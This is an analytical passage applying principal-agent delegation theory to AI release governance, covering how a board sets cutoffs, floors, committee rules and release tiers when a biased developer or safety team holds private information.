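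Three conditions, which Garfagnini and colleagues credit to Li and Suen, determine the agent's cutoff a and the two edges of the principal's handover range, t₁ and t₂. Let l(s) be how many times likelier the signal s is when the project is good than when it is bad, and let L(range) be the same ratio when one knows only that a signal lies in some range. Let T_P and T_A be the ratios that the principal and the agent need before they are willing to accept. Then:

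- l(a) × L(between t₁ and t₂) = T_A
- l(t₁) × L(above a) = T_P
- l(t₂) × L(below a) = T_P

The first condition makes the agent indifferent at its cutoff, given that the principal has handed over the decision. The second makes a principal at the lower edge indifferent between accepting and rejecting the project when the agent says yes. The third makes a principal at the upper edge indifferent between accepting and rejecting it when the agent says no.

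Their example is easiest to follow if good and bad projects are equally likely. The principal gains 1 from accepting a good project and loses 1 from accepting a bad one, so it wants to accept if the project has at least a 50% chance of being good. The agent also loses 1 from a bad project but gains 1.8 from a good one, so it needs only a 36% chance. With the graded signals used earlier, a signal of 0.3 means that the project has a 30% chance of being good on that evidence alone. The principal keeps the decision when its signal is below 0.375 or above 0.875. Otherwise it delegates to the agent, who accepts the project if the agent's own signal is at least 0.25.

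The agent lowers its cutoff from the 0.36 it would use acting alone because the handover is itself evidence that the project is good. On that evidence alone, the chance of a good project is 62.5%. The principal's range for handing over cases is lopsided for a related reason. An eager agent's yes multiplies the odds of a good project by only 5/3, while its no divides them by seven, so the principal consults the agent even when already fairly confident of accepting.

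The table compares this arrangement with others for the same two parties. The payoff is the share of good projects accepted minus the share of bad ones accepted.

| Arrangement | Principal's payoff |
|---|---|
| Agent decides every case on its own signal | 0.459 |
| Principal decides every case on its own signal | 0.500 |
| Acceptance needs a yes from both | 0.574 |
| Principal hands over only the middle cases | 0.594 |
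| Principal hears advice in three grades, then decides | 0.600 |
| Principal commits in advance to the best edges | 0.605 |
| Principal shows the agent its signal, and the agent decides | 0.644 |
| Principal sees both signals and decides | 0.667 |

Garfagnini and colleagues prove that requiring two signatures, a common safeguard, does worse than handing over the middle cases. The agent's yes counts only if the principal also says yes, so the agent assumes the principal's signal is favourable and lowers its own cutoff, here to 0.19. Handing over every case above a lower edge leads to the same result. The principal did not need to set an upper edge when the evidence was public, but it does when the evidence is private, because also handing over its strongest cases would make the agent less careful with the doubtful ones.

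### Better than handing over the middle cases

If the principal asked the expert for a yes or no and kept the decision, the outcome would be the same as handing over the middle cases. Asking for a yes or no also gave the same outcome as handing over the decision when the principal was uninformed but willing to follow the advice. But an informed principal can gain by asking for a graded answer, which didn't help an uninformed one.

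In the example, the agent can report that its evidence is weak, middling or strong, with the divisions at signals of about 0.05 and 0.27. The principal accepts if its own signal is above 0.37 after a strong report, 0.84 after a middling one, or 0.97 after a weak one. Even an eager agent has no reason to claim strong evidence when it has very little. Changing the report from middling to strong affects the decision only if the principal's signal is between 0.37 and 0.84, and an agent with so little evidence does not want the project accepted in those cases. Under delegation, the principal can't use this extra detail because it must choose whether to hand over the decision before hearing from the agent.

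The improvement is small, from 0.594 to 0.600, and further grades would add almost nothing. The principal does slightly better still if it fixes the edges before seeing its own signal. The best edges are then about 0.29 and 0.75, both lower than before. The principal now hands over more of its weak cases and fewer of its strong ones, so a handover is only slightly favorable evidence, and the agent raises its cutoff from 0.25 to 0.34.

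Garfagnini and colleagues prove that this kind of commitment outperforms the yes-or-no arrangement when the principal needs even odds and the signals have this graded form. They do not compare it with graded advice in general, though it does better in the example. Under the same assumptions, they also prove that handing over every case is never optimal, because the principal would then ignore its own signal even when that signal was almost conclusive. If it accepted its very best cases without asking the agent, it would use more of its own information and make the agent more careful with the rest.

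The committed edges would be hard to maintain. A principal with a signal of 0.30 has promised to hand over the decision, but even after the agent's yes it would think the project had only a 46% chance of being good. It will want to keep the decision and reject the project, and because nobody else sees its signal, nobody can tell whether it has broken the promise. If the agent suspects the principal will do this, the agent goes back to its lower cutoff and the benefit of the commitment is lost.

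Showing the agent the evidence helps more than any of these refinements, provided the principal can prove what it has seen. In the example, the agent then decides every case using both signals, and the payoff rises to 0.644. The remaining loss comes entirely from the agent's lower standard. A board or government with private evidence should therefore consider whether it can share that evidence before it spends much effort refining the limits of a secret handover range. If the agent were more biased, the board or government would still need to decide some cases itself, but it could select them with an ordinary rule based on public evidence.

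### Control through a second expert

A principal can also delegate selectively by choosing the decision-making process. In *Decision-making in Committees*, Li and Suen (2009) consider a principal that has no evidence of its own and can hand a yes/no decision to two experts with different biases. The principal chooses whether acceptance needs one yes or two. If it leans towards rejection, it can require two, which gives the more cautious expert an effective veto. If it leans towards acceptance, it can require only one.

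Suppose a board needs even odds to release a model, while its developer needs 36% and its safety team needs 64%, and each of these two experts has a private signal like those above. If either expert decided alone, the board's payoff would be 0.459 on the same scale. Requiring both to approve raises it to 0.518, but only because the experts adjust to each other. The developer relies on the safety team to catch bad models and lowers its cutoff from 0.36 to 0.13, while the safety team lowers its own from 0.64 to 0.58. If each kept the cutoff it would use alone, the payoff would still be 0.459. Two experts who shared the board's standard would give it 0.593.

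Li and Suen find that a principal whose preference lies between those of two experts always does better by delegating to them than by deciding uninformed. The widest range of principals would therefore accept two experts with extreme and opposite biases. But such experts are less useful, because the more they disagree, the more each distorts their vote to offset the other's.

Li and Suen show that a board that already has a cautious safety team and is choosing a second member does better with somebody whose view lies between its own and the team's than with somebody who shares its own view exactly, because the team then has less reason to exaggerate. They add that the board should not monitor how the experts reach their decision, because what it learned might tempt it to overrule them. Boards often want a full account of the safety team's disagreements with the developer, and this is an argument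 against asking for one before the decision is final.

### Mandates that make decisions worse

Xu considers a rule that would take away the board's choice about when to hand over by requiring a human expert to make the final decision in every case. Whenever the expert's cutoff differs from the principal's and no result of the expert's private check is conclusive, this rule makes the decision worse at some levels of public evidence. In the example with the developer, those levels run from 50% to 68%. Xu treats the European Union's AI Act, which requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively, as such a rule. That is a strong reading, since someone can oversee a system without making each decision.

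Requiring the public evidence to be as accurate as possible can also leave the board worse off, even when the board is free to keep the decision. Suppose the public evidence puts a model's safety at 98%. The board hands over the decision and gets 0.844, because the developer still holds the model back if its own check fails. A further public test would move the 98% to either 97% or 99%, with equal chance. At 97% the board hands over again and gets 0.816. At 99% the developer would release the model even if its check failed, so the check no longer affects the decision and the board gets 0.80. The board therefore averages 0.808 with the extra test, compared with 0.844 without it.

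Xu concludes that the best public test may be one designed to be one-sided, as informative as possible in one direction and limited in the other. For the board with a model at 98%, a good result should raise the figure to no more than about 98.8%, the highest level at which a failed check still stops the developer. A much stronger test would not need this limit. If it moved the figure to either 50% or 99.9%, the board's average payoff would be about 0.94, well above its payoff with no test. Moderately good tests cause the harm because they lead the developer to disregard its own check but are too weak to replace it.

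Both results describe what can happen at particular levels of evidence. They assume that the board knows the developer's cutoff and the accuracy of its check, and that the developer weighs evidence correctly. They also assume that the board controls the public test, but in practice the developer may run it. A board that withheld test results based on a rough guess about these things could easily do more harm than publishing them would have done.

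The fact-checking experiment also gives some reason to publish. Agarwal and colleagues found that, for the cases left to people, the best policy was to show them the AI's full estimate, even though people put in less effort when the AI was confident. But showing it added very little once the AI was deciding the cases it was sure of, and most of the benefit came from choosing which cases to hand over. That benefit can shrink as the public evidence improves. When Agarwal and colleagues replaced the estimates from GPT-4o, the OpenAI model used in the experiment, with estimates from the much newer GPT-5.6 Sol, they calculated that the best policy would still leave some cases to people, but would be barely more accurate than leaving none.

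## Letting the expert choose the approval cutoff within limits

A board that must approve or reject one model without test results has only three useful rules, and none of them gives the developer partial discretion. Partial discretion becomes possible if a test is still to come, because the board can then let the developer choose, within limits, the score the model must reach. The release decision is still yes or no, but the required score can vary by degree, so the developer can choose 0.6 instead of 0.5.

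The standard results about intervals and caps apply almost unchanged to the choice of cutoff, as long as the board can block the release of a model that scores below the limit.

### From a yes/no decision to a choice on a scale

Suppose both parties will see the result of a safety test, a score s that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The developer also knows something about the model that the board does not, such as how much damage it could do in the wrong hands. Call this the developer's type, t. The higher t is, the less attractive a release is at any given score. Kolotilin and Zapechelnyuk analyse a problem of this kind, which runs as follows:

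1. The board announces a menu of permitted cutoffs.
2. The developer, who knows t but not yet s, picks a cutoff y from the menu.
3. The score arrives, and the model goes out if s is at least y.

Let u(s, t) be what the developer gains by releasing a model of type t that scores s, with no release worth zero. Its expected payoff from choosing y adds up these gains over all the scores that lead to a release:

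U(y, t) = ∫ u(s, t) ds, taken from s = y to s = 1.

The board's expected payoff is the same integral with its own gain, v(s, t), in place of u(s, t).

Raising the cutoff slightly removes the releases with the lowest scores. The developer wants this only while those releases would lose it money or reputation. Because u rises with the score, each type has one favourite cutoff, the score at which u is zero.

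The score no longer appears in the problem. An expert who knows t chooses a number y, and prefers a different y for each t. This is an ordinary delegation problem, in which t is the state, y is the action and the menu of cutoffs is the delegation set.

Kolotilin and Zapechelnyuk assume that s and t are both uniformly distributed, which is less restrictive than it looks, since any score can be replaced by its percentile. They also assume that s and t are independent, which matters more. If dangerous models tend to get particular scores, the same disagreement over the cutoff will harm the board more for some models than for others.

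### The best floor

In the simplest case, the board gains s − t from a release and the developer gains s − t + b. If the board knew what the developer knows, it would require a score of at least t, while the developer would prefer a cutoff of only t − b.

If a model has t = 0.5 and its developer has b = 0.2, the developer, left alone, sets the cutoff at 0.3. The score falls between 0.3 and 0.5 one time in five, and the board then loses 0.1 on average from the release, so its expected loss is 0.02. Doubling the distance between the cutoff and the board's ideal would double both the frequency of bad releases and their average harm. With a cutoff of y, the board's expected loss is therefore (y − t)²/2, and the developer's is (y − t + b)²/2.

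As in the standard example, losses are squared and the bias is constant, but here the developer wants a lower number than the board does. The best menu therefore has a floor at b instead of a cap at 1 − b, and the developer may choose any cutoff at or above the floor. With b = 0.2, the developer picks the floor whenever t is below 0.4. The floor equals the average state in those cases, just as the cap equals the average state in the cases where the expert picks the cap.

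The table gives the board's expected loss, compared with a board that knew t and set the cutoff itself.

| Bias b | One fixed cutoff of 0.5 | Developer chooses any cutoff | Enforced floor at b | Floor at b that the developer can bypass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0417 | 0.0047 | 0.0043 | 0.0047 |
| 0.2 | 0.0417 | 0.0173 | 0.0147 | 0.0177 |
| 0.3 | 0.0417 | 0.0360 | 0.0270 | 0.0371 |
| 0.4 | 0.0417 | 0.0587 | 0.0373 | 0.0613 |
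| 0.5 | 0.0417 | 0.0833 | 0.0417 | 0.0885 |

In the standard example, the losses with an enforced floor are half those with the cap. A free developer does slightly less than half the harm, because it can't set a cutoff below 0, which already approves every model.

A board that knew t would gain 0.167 on average. When b = 0.2, a board that doesn't know t gains 0.125 from one fixed cutoff, 0.149 from letting the developer choose any cutoff, and 0.152 from letting the developer choose any cutoff at or above a floor. Most of the improvement over the fixed cutoff therefore comes from letting the developer choose at all. The floor matters much more when the bias is larger. From about b = 0.33, giving the developer free choice is worse than a fixed cutoff, but free choice above a floor remains better than a fixed cutoff until b reaches 0.5. The floor rises smoothly over this range, so directors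 who disagree slightly about the bias will disagree only slightly about where to set the floor.

The board doesn't need to set the floor exactly right. A floor at f changes the board's loss by f³/6 − b²f/2, where b is the developer's bias, so any floor below about 1.73b reduces the loss. With b = 0.2, any floor up to about 0.35 helps. If the board is unsure of the bias, the best floor is the square root of the average of b². For a bias that is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.3, this is about 0.22, slightly above the average bias of 0.2, because the board's loss rises more than proportionally with the bias.

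The floor moves one for one with the bias because t can take any value. The lower edge of a decide-or-defer rule moves the same way when the developer has graded evidence, whereas a fixed edge was enough for a pass-or-fail check.

Commitment also becomes valuable again, because the board can adjust a cutoff by a small amount, which it could not do with a "go". With b = 0.2, a board that treats the developer's cutoff only as advice loses 0.0304, about twice what it loses if it sets a floor and sticks to it.

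### A floor the developer can get around

Kolotilin and Zapechelnyuk require every menu of cutoffs to contain 0 and 1. In their model, the expert learns only whether the score is above or below the cutoff it chose, and then decides for itself whether to release. It can therefore always ignore the result, and releasing regardless is the same as choosing a cutoff of 0, while never releasing is the same as choosing a cutoff of 1.

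Whether the same is true of a release decision depends on who controls the release. A board with sole control over deployment can exclude 0 from the options, but a government can't do so if it asks a developer to publish a pass mark and has no power to stop a model that fails.

Suppose b = 0.2 and the official floor is 0.2, but the developer can also release a model regardless of its score, which is equivalent to a cutoff of 0. A developer that prefers a cutoff of 0.05 will choose 0 because it is closer than 0.2. The developer therefore ignores the test for every model with t below 0.3. The board's expected loss is 0.0177, which is higher than the 0.0173 it would expect with no floor.

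A different floor would not help, because a floor at f that the developer can bypass adds f³/24 to the loss whatever the bias. The developer can still choose 0, so the floor only removes the cutoffs between 0 and f from the menu, and in the standard example, too, gaps only added scatter. With these payoffs and evenly spread types, a board that cannot rule out a cutoff of 0 can do no better than permit every cutoff.

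Options outside the principal's control also tend to widen the best menu in other delegation problems. *Persuasion Meets Delegation* applies its theorem to a regulator that caps a monopolist's price and finds that the best cap is higher if the firm can shut down, because a tight cap may then eliminate the whole market instead of only lowering the price. *The Economics of Convex Function Intervals* (2025) has a more general version, in which the best delegation set grows as the agent's outside options improve.

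Enforcement need not be perfect, though. Suppose the developer can bypass the floor for some models and knows which ones, and that whether it can do so is independent of t. A floor at b still lowers the board's average loss if it holds for more than one model in nine. The best floor is a little lower than it would be if the developer could never bypass it. For b = 0.2, it is about 0.18 if the floor holds for half of the models.

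With a cautious agent, the limit is reversed. A safety team that wants a cutoff of t + b needs a ceiling at 1 − b, so with b = 0.2 any model that scores above 0.8 must be released even if the team objects. The losses are the same as in the table, but the team can get around the limit by refusing every release. Boards may find this harder to prevent, because launching over the safety team's refusal to sign is much harder than blocking a launch the team wants. The team may well be able to bypass a ceiling on its caution.

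### Choosing in advance or judging each result

Letting the developer see the score before deciding, subject to a minimum score, leads to exactly the same releases as having it choose a cutoff in advance. A developer that chooses in advance picks the minimum or its own preferred cutoff, whichever is higher. A developer that decides afterwards releases the model if the score s reaches both the minimum and its preferred cutoff, which is the same condition.

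The equivalence assumes that nothing changes between the two moments. If the developer learns more about the model before the second, waiting is better. In the extreme case, a developer with b = 0.2 knows nothing about t when it has to choose, so it picks 0.3 for every model. The board then loses 0.0617, which is more than it would lose with a fixed cutoff of 0.5 and more than the 0.0147 it would lose if the developer judged each result once it knew t.

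Pressure to launch, by contrast, favors an early choice. Suppose the developer's bias is 0.2 while the launch is months away but rises to 0.4 once customers are waiting. If it chooses its cutoff early, the board loses 0.0147. If it waits to judge the result under the same minimum score of 0.2, the board loses 0.0440, again more than with the fixed cutoff. So a board should ask for an early choice when it worries mainly about deadlines, and allow a late one when the developer is still finding out what the model can do. The board can also combine the two by having the developer commit early and letting it raise its cutoff later but not lower it. The developer can then respond to late bad news, and pressure to launch can't lower the cutoff, but late good news can't lower it either.

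Choosing the cutoff early also leaves better evidence for an audit. A board that knows the developer's bias can infer t from a chosen cutoff of 0.5, but if it sees only that a model scoring 0.9 was released, it learns almost nothing about what cutoff the developer would have chosen.

The simple match between a cutoff and a minimum score no longer holds when the menu has a gap. Suppose the board permits only cutoffs up to 0.4 and from 0.6 upwards. A developer that wanted 0.45 chooses 0.4, and one that wanted 0.55 chooses 0.6. No minimum score produces this behaviour in a developer that sees the exact result. To reproduce it, the board would have to report any score between 0.4 and 0.6 only as falling in that range. The developer would then treat the score as 0.5, the average for the range, and release the model if its preferred cutoff was below 0.5. The developer that wanted 0.45 would release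 every model in the range, and the one that wanted 0.55 would release none, just as under the menu.

So for a yes/no decision, limiting which cutoffs the expert may choose is equivalent to limiting what the expert learns about the score. Kolotilin and Zapechelnyuk use this equivalence as the middle step in proving a more general theorem, which links delegation to persuasion, where the principal leaves the agent free to act but controls how much the agent learns. For every delegation problem that meets their conditions, there is a persuasion problem with the roles of states and decisions swapped. Each set of permitted decisions in the delegation problem corresponds to a way of dividing the states into bands in the persuasion problem, and both give the principal the same expected payoff, up to a change of units.

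The theorem in the 2019 working paper covers fixed menus and fixed bands. The version Kolotilin and Zapechelnyuk published in 2025 also covers random rules, as long as higher states lead to higher decisions. When the marginal payoffs are linear, as in the floor example, it covers all random rules.

Despite the theorem, hiding information from an agent and removing some of its actions can give different results for the same principal and agent. Suppose an agent wants its action to match a state that is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. If it learns only whether the state is above 1/3, it chooses 1/6 when the state is below that point and 2/3 when it is above. If it knows the state but may choose only 1/6 or 2/3, it switches at 5/12, halfway between them. The two approaches give the same result in the cutoff problem because the final decision is a yes or a no.

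Whoever draws the bands has a lot of power. Kolotilin and Zapechelnyuk rework a well-known example in which a prosecutor decides what a judge will find out. The judge convicts if the suspect is at least as likely to be guilty as innocent, and 30% of suspects are guilty. The prosecutor can get convictions in 60% of cases by putting all the guilty suspects in one band with an equal number of innocent ones. A developer has similar power if it decides how to summarise test scores for a board. If 30% of its models are safe and the board releases any model that is at least as likely to be safe as unsafe, a carefully drawn "pass" band could get 60% of them released. The board should set the reporting bands itself or ask for the raw scores.

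### When to forbid cutoffs in the middle

When types are evenly spread, a gap of width g in the menu lowers the board's payoff by g³/24. Other distributions of t can make a gap worthwhile, and we can tell whether one does by comparing the menu with banded scores.

Let ν(m) be the board's expected payoff when the developer knows only that the score lies in a band with average m. Only developers with low enough t release the model, and ν(m) averages the board's gain over them. Forbidding the cutoffs inside a band replaces the average of ν over that band with the value of ν at the band's average score. This lowers the board's payoff if ν bends upwards over the band, because the average of ν is then higher than the value that replaces it, and raises the payoff if ν bends downwards.

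In the uniform example, ν(m) is (m² − b²)/2 for averages up to 1 − b and then rises in a straight line with a steeper slope. It never bends downwards, so no gap helps. Kolotilin and Zapechelnyuk work out what the best menu looks like for other shapes when the principal can exclude any decision:

| Shape of ν over the range that matters | Best menu |
|---|---|
| Bends upwards throughout | An unbroken range |
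| Bends downwards throughout | At most two separate cutoffs |
| Bends upwards, then downwards | A range, plus one higher cutoff |
| Bends downwards, then upwards | One low cutoff, plus a higher range |

When the bias b is constant, the curve bends downwards only where the likelihood of a type grows with t at a proportional rate above 1/b. At a rate of 1/b, the likelihood is multiplied by about 2.7 over a distance equal to the bias. With b = 0.2, types near 0.6 would have to be more than 2.7 times as likely as types near 0.4. With b = 0.05, the likelihood would have to grow that much over a distance of only 0.05. A gap is therefore less likely to be useful when the developer's preferences are closer to the board's.

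Rapid growth of this sort occurs when models come in distinct kinds. Suppose half of a developer's models lack some dangerous capability and should require a score of 0.3 for approval, while the other half have it and should require 0.8. The developer knows which is which and has a bias of 0.2. If the board sets a floor of 0.3 and permits everything above it, the developer chooses 0.3 for the first kind, which is right, and 0.6 for the second, which gives the board a loss of 0.02 each time. If the board permits only 0.3 and 0.8, the developer still chooses 0.3 for the first kind, but it chooses 0.8 for the second because 0.8 is closer than 0.3 to the 0.6 it wants. The board then gets its ideal cutoff for every model without knowing which kind it is.

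This works if the two required scores differ by more than twice the bias. When they are closer, a menu of the board's two ideal cutoffs backfires. If the second kind needed only 0.6, the developer would want 0.4 and would choose 0.3 from a menu of 0.3 and 0.6. The board would lose 0.045 on each such model, more than twice the 0.02 it would lose with an unbroken range. Leaving a gap relies on the board knowing what score each kind of model needs, so a board without good evidence on that should leave the range unbroken.

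Allowing gaps also means that a better-aligned developer should not always get more discretion, though boards are likely to find that rule natural. Holmström proved a version of the rule, now called the ally principle, for a principal restricted to intervals. In *The comparative statics of persuasion*, Curello and Sinander (2026) point out that it fails when the principal may use any set, and they use the link with persuasion to study which changes do justify more discretion. If ν becomes more convex in a certain loose sense, the principal never wants strictly less discretion, whatever the distribution of scores. For the principal to want more, ν must also meet a further condition on its shape. They show that no general conclusion follows, except in trivial cases, when ν stays the same and only the distribution of scores changes, as might happen when a laboratory replaces its test suite.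 A board that changes its tests therefore has to work out the menu again.

### When the board has no idea which models are likely

The best floor and the case for a gap both depend on how likely different values of t are. A board that can't estimate this might again minimize its worst-case loss, this time taking the worst case over all values of t but still averaging over the test scores.

The all-or-nothing result that He and colleagues proved for fixed rules also holds for cutoffs. When b = 0.2, it implies that the board should give the expert full discretion. The board then loses at most 0.02, and no fixed menu guarantees a smaller loss.

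Like full discretion, a floor at 0.2 achieves this. A model that needs no test at all (t = 0) then faces a cutoff 0.2 too high, which gives a loss of 0.02, and no other type has a larger loss. This floor is also the best on average when types are evenly spread, so a board that can't decide whether to minimize the average or the worst-case loss can adopt it. A higher floor would raise the worst-case loss.

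The board can use the same floor without knowing the bias exactly. If it knows only that b is at most 0.2, a floor at 0.2 still keeps the loss to 0.02 or less. That floor may be too strict on average, though. For example, if the developer's bias is really 0.1, the floor raises the average loss slightly, from 0.0047 to 0.0050.

Random menus can do better in the worst case. He and colleagues work out the best ones, as do McGovern, Napp and Zheng (2026) in *Prior-Free Delegation*. With squared losses, both parties dislike a cutoff that varies at random around its average. The board can therefore offer the developer a choice between a fixed high cutoff and a random one with a lower average. A developer with a safe model will accept the uncertainty to get the lower average, but one with a dangerous model will not find the lower average worth the uncertainty.

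The best random rule from He and colleagues can be reversed to fit a developer that wants low cutoffs. It then has a high default cutoff and does not allow cutoffs just below that default. In some draws, it also lets the developer choose from a lower range whose ends are random. If cutoffs just below the default were allowed, even the developer of the most dangerous model would choose one.

All this helps very little when the bias is modest. With b = 0.2, the formula in *Delegation without Priors* gives a default of about 0.80 with a gap of width 0.004 below it, and the worst-case loss falls by only 2%. The gain is larger with b = 0.5, where the simple lottery described earlier for that bias, turned over in the same way, cuts the worst-case loss by a quarter. By the formula, no random menu can cut it by more than about a third at that bias. Cutoffs may not be able to achieve that bound, because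 the best rule sometimes has to permit actions beyond the principal's own range, and a cutoff below 0 has the same effect as a cutoff of 0.

A lottery over cutoffs is at least easier to accept than a lottery over releases. The board makes the draw before the test, when nobody knows whether it will affect the outcome, so it never has to block an approved model because of a random draw. In a two-stage version that He and colleagues also describe, the board announces the drawn limit, and the developer either takes the default or applies for discretion, which the board then grants with a fixed probability. If the developer had to apply before seeing the limit, it would compare the default with an average of everything it might get, and the rule would generally lose some of its protection.

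McGovern and colleagues allow the bias to vary with the state, which may suit AI developers better. A developer and its board might agree almost entirely about the most dangerous models, which could ruin them both, but disagree about the rest. If their disagreement about the most dangerous models is small enough, the best rule gives the developer its preferred cutoff for those models without a lottery. The rule uses random cutoffs for moderately dangerous models and the same lottery for all of the safest ones.

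They also consider a developer whose cutoffs vary too little, so that it is too strict with safe models and too lenient with dangerous ones. The best rule then uses a lottery even for the model on which the two parties agree, because developers with quite different models would all choose a moderate cutoff if it were available with certainty.

McGovern and colleagues prove that a principal who knows nothing about how the states are distributed or related gains nothing from tying several release decisions together, provided the disagreement has a similar form in each decision. Tying decisions together could mean, for example, letting the developer choose a low cutoff for one model only if it accepts a high one for another. In the worst case, all the models are alike, so the developer has nothing to trade off.

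These rules depend heavily on the assumption that the principal knows nothing about the distribution of the state. He and colleagues cite related work in which the principal knows the average state but not the rest of the distribution. The best rules there are unbroken intervals, or lotteries over them, so a board that can reasonably estimate the average required score has much less reason to put a gap in its menu.

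## Choosing how many release tiers to allow

A board can also permit options between go and no-go, and AI developers already have several. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) recounts Solaiman's gradient of release, which has six tiers from most closed to most open: fully closed, staged release, hosted access, access through a programming interface, downloadable weights (the numbers that make up the model) and fully open. The board has to decide how many of these tiers the developer may choose from, and whether to include the most open one.

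### What another tier is worth

In the standard example, states are evenly spread and losses are squared. Suppose the developer, whose preferred release level is b higher than the board's, may choose only tiers spaced h apart, from 0 (no release) to 1 (full release). Setting h = 1 gives a go/no-go decision, h = 0.5 adds one tier in the middle, and h = 0.25 gives five tiers in all.

If the state is θ, the developer takes the tier closest to θ + b, so it chooses a middle tier at a when θ is between a − h/2 − b and a + h/2 − b. Over that range, the action exceeds the board's ideal by an amount spread evenly between b − h/2 and b + h/2. The average square of this excess is the square of the range's midpoint plus a twelfth of the square of its width, or b² + h²/12.

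The two end tiers give the same average. The developer picks 0 for states up to h/2 − b and 1 for states above 1 − h/2 − b. Together these ranges have length h, and their contribution to the loss is

(h/2 − b)³/3 + (h/2 + b)³/3 = h(b² + h²/12).

The board's expected loss is therefore h²/12 + b². This holds when b is at most h/2, because the developer never chooses 0 if b is larger.

With b = 0.1, the loss is 0.093 for a go/no-go decision, 0.031 with three tiers and 0.015 with five, compared with 0.010 when the developer may take any action. The first middle tier removes two thirds of the loss. Doubling the number of steps cuts the h²/12 term to a quarter but leaves b² unchanged, so a board soon gains more from finding a less biased developer than from adding tiers. *Mechanism Design with Limited Information* (Bergemann, Shen and colleagues, 2010) finds that when a seller can offer only n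 versions of a product, the loss from that limit likewise shrinks in proportion to 1/n².

The table extends the calculation to finer tiers and a larger bias. It also shows the loss when the board removes tiers from the top of the menu wherever that helps.

| Tiers | Bias 0.1, all tiers allowed | Bias 0.1, best top tier | Bias 0.3, all tiers allowed | Bias 0.3, best top tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
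| 2 | 0.0933 | 0.0933 (top tier 1) | 0.1733 | 0.1733 (top tier 1) |
| 3 | 0.0308 | 0.0308 (top tier 1) | 0.0971 | 0.0833 (top tier 0.5) |
| 5 | 0.0152 | 0.0152 (top tier 1) | 0.0766 | 0.0580 (top tier 0.75) |
| 9 | 0.0105 | 0.0098 (top tier 0.875) | 0.0737 | 0.0561 (top tier 0.75) |
| Every level from 0 to 1 | 0.0093 | 0.0087 (cap 0.9) | 0.0720 | 0.0540 (cap 0.7) |

### When to withdraw the top tier

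The board should allow full release if, in the cases where the developer would choose it, the board on average prefers it to the next tier down. The developer chooses full release when the state is above 1 − h/2 − b, and those states average 1 − h/4 − b/2. The board prefers full release if that average is above 1 − h/2, the midpoint between the top two tiers, which is true when b is less than h/2. Withdrawing the top tier changes the board's loss by h(h²/4 − b²), so it reduces the loss once b exceeds h/2.

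Repeating the same comparison for each lower tier shows that the highest tier the board should allow is the one closest to 1 − b, the best cap on a continuous scale. When there are few tiers, the closest one is full release. At b = 0.1, the board should allow full release if there are five tiers or fewer, is indifferent if there are six, and should withdraw it if there are seven or more. Withdrawing it gains the board little, only 0.0008 with nine tiers.

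The number of tiers matters much more at b = 0.3. With three tiers, the board should withdraw full release, and the developer then always picks the middle tier because it never wants a release level below 0.3. The board has in effect imposed limited release on every model. With five tiers, the developer still has a choice after the board withdraws the top one. The board can therefore give the developer a middle level of discretion only if there are enough tiers to leave it a choice under the cap.

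These thresholds assume that states near 1 are as likely as any others. If the likelihood of a state instead falls linearly to zero at 1, so that few models deserve full release, the board should withdraw the top tier once b exceeds h/4. With b = 0.1 and five tiers, the board should then withdraw the top tier rather than keep it. The thresholds also assume squared losses, under which releasing a model one tier too high is no worse than holding it one tier too low. A board that considers releasing too far worse should withdraw the top tier at a lower b.

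Real tiers are unlikely to be evenly spaced. A developer can shut down hosted access but can't take back weights that people have downloaded, so the step to releasing weights may be much bigger than the ones before it. In the example, each gap of width g between tiers adds g³/12 to the loss, so one wide gap can add more than many narrow ones. With five tiers at 0, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 1, the loss is 0.0288 when b = 0.1, hardly better than with three evenly spaced tiers. A board that wants a finer menu should look for a tier to add in its widest gap.

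The board can do better with the same number of tiers if it can choose what each one consists of. The best three-tier menu with "no release" as an option has tiers at 0, 0.39 and 0.78, and it reduces the board's loss from 0.031 to 0.021. The developer's bias explains little of this, since the best tiers for an unbiased developer are 0, 0.4 and 0.8. With so few tiers, one at the very top of the scale is wasted because it suits only the most extreme models.

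### Tiers that do not lie on one scale

All of this assumes that everyone agrees which of two tiers is more open. *Beyond Release* (2025) separates access into resourcing, usability and utility, and points out that a convenient user interface can let malicious people with few computer skills use a model, whether or not its weights are public. For that kind of misuse, a free chatbot might be more dangerous than downloadable weights. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* instead sorts access by the user's purpose, into learning, exploration and frontier work, and would have regulators administer the tiers.

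Adding release tiers helps more slowly when access has several dimensions. *A Quantization Procedure for Nonlinear Pricing with an Application to Electricity Markets* (2023) cites a bound on the loss from a menu of n options that shrinks like 1/n^(2/d), where d is the number of dimensions. With one dimension, doubling the number of options cuts this bound to a quarter. The same cut takes four times as many options with two dimensions and eight times as many with three.

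Having more than one decision to make also gives the board another way to control the developer. *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World* (2022) shows that when an agent is too biased to trust with either of two decisions separately, the principal can still gain by fixing their sum and letting the agent choose the difference. Suppose a developer and a board must decide how many people can use a model and how much it may do for each user, and the developer wants both levels set b higher than the board does. Because the bias is the same on both, they want the same difference between the two levels. If the right levels are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, fixing both at 0.5 gives the board a total loss of 0.167. Fixing the sum at 1 and letting the developer choose the split halves this to 0.083, however large b is. A board could apply this by limiting total exposure and letting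 the developer trade users against capabilities, provided the board can put the two in comparable units.

The example also leaves out what people can learn from a limited release. An interviewee in *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) proposed opening a system in stages, starting with research papers, then an interface, and then the weights once people understand its safety better. Middle tiers are worth more than the table shows if they produce this kind of information.

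### When a middle tier does harm

In the example with evenly spread states, removing one middle tier makes the board worse off by h³/2 for any bias b up to h/2. The board still has two reasons to remove one. A developer may choose a middle tier when its model belongs in another, and with a middle tier available, the developer may not bother to find out where the model belongs.

A middle tier can lead a biased developer to over-release when models come in a few distinct kinds. Suppose three equally common kinds belong in tiers 0, 0.5 and 1. A developer with a bias below 0.25 puts every model in the right tier. At a bias of 0.3, it releases the first two kinds one tier too far, and the board's average loss is 0.167. If the board removes the middle tier, the developer holds back the first kind, because the 0.3 it wants is closer to no release than to full release. It still releases the second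 kind in full, but the board's average loss halves to 0.083. Go/no-go is therefore better than these three tiers for biases between 0.25 and 0.5.

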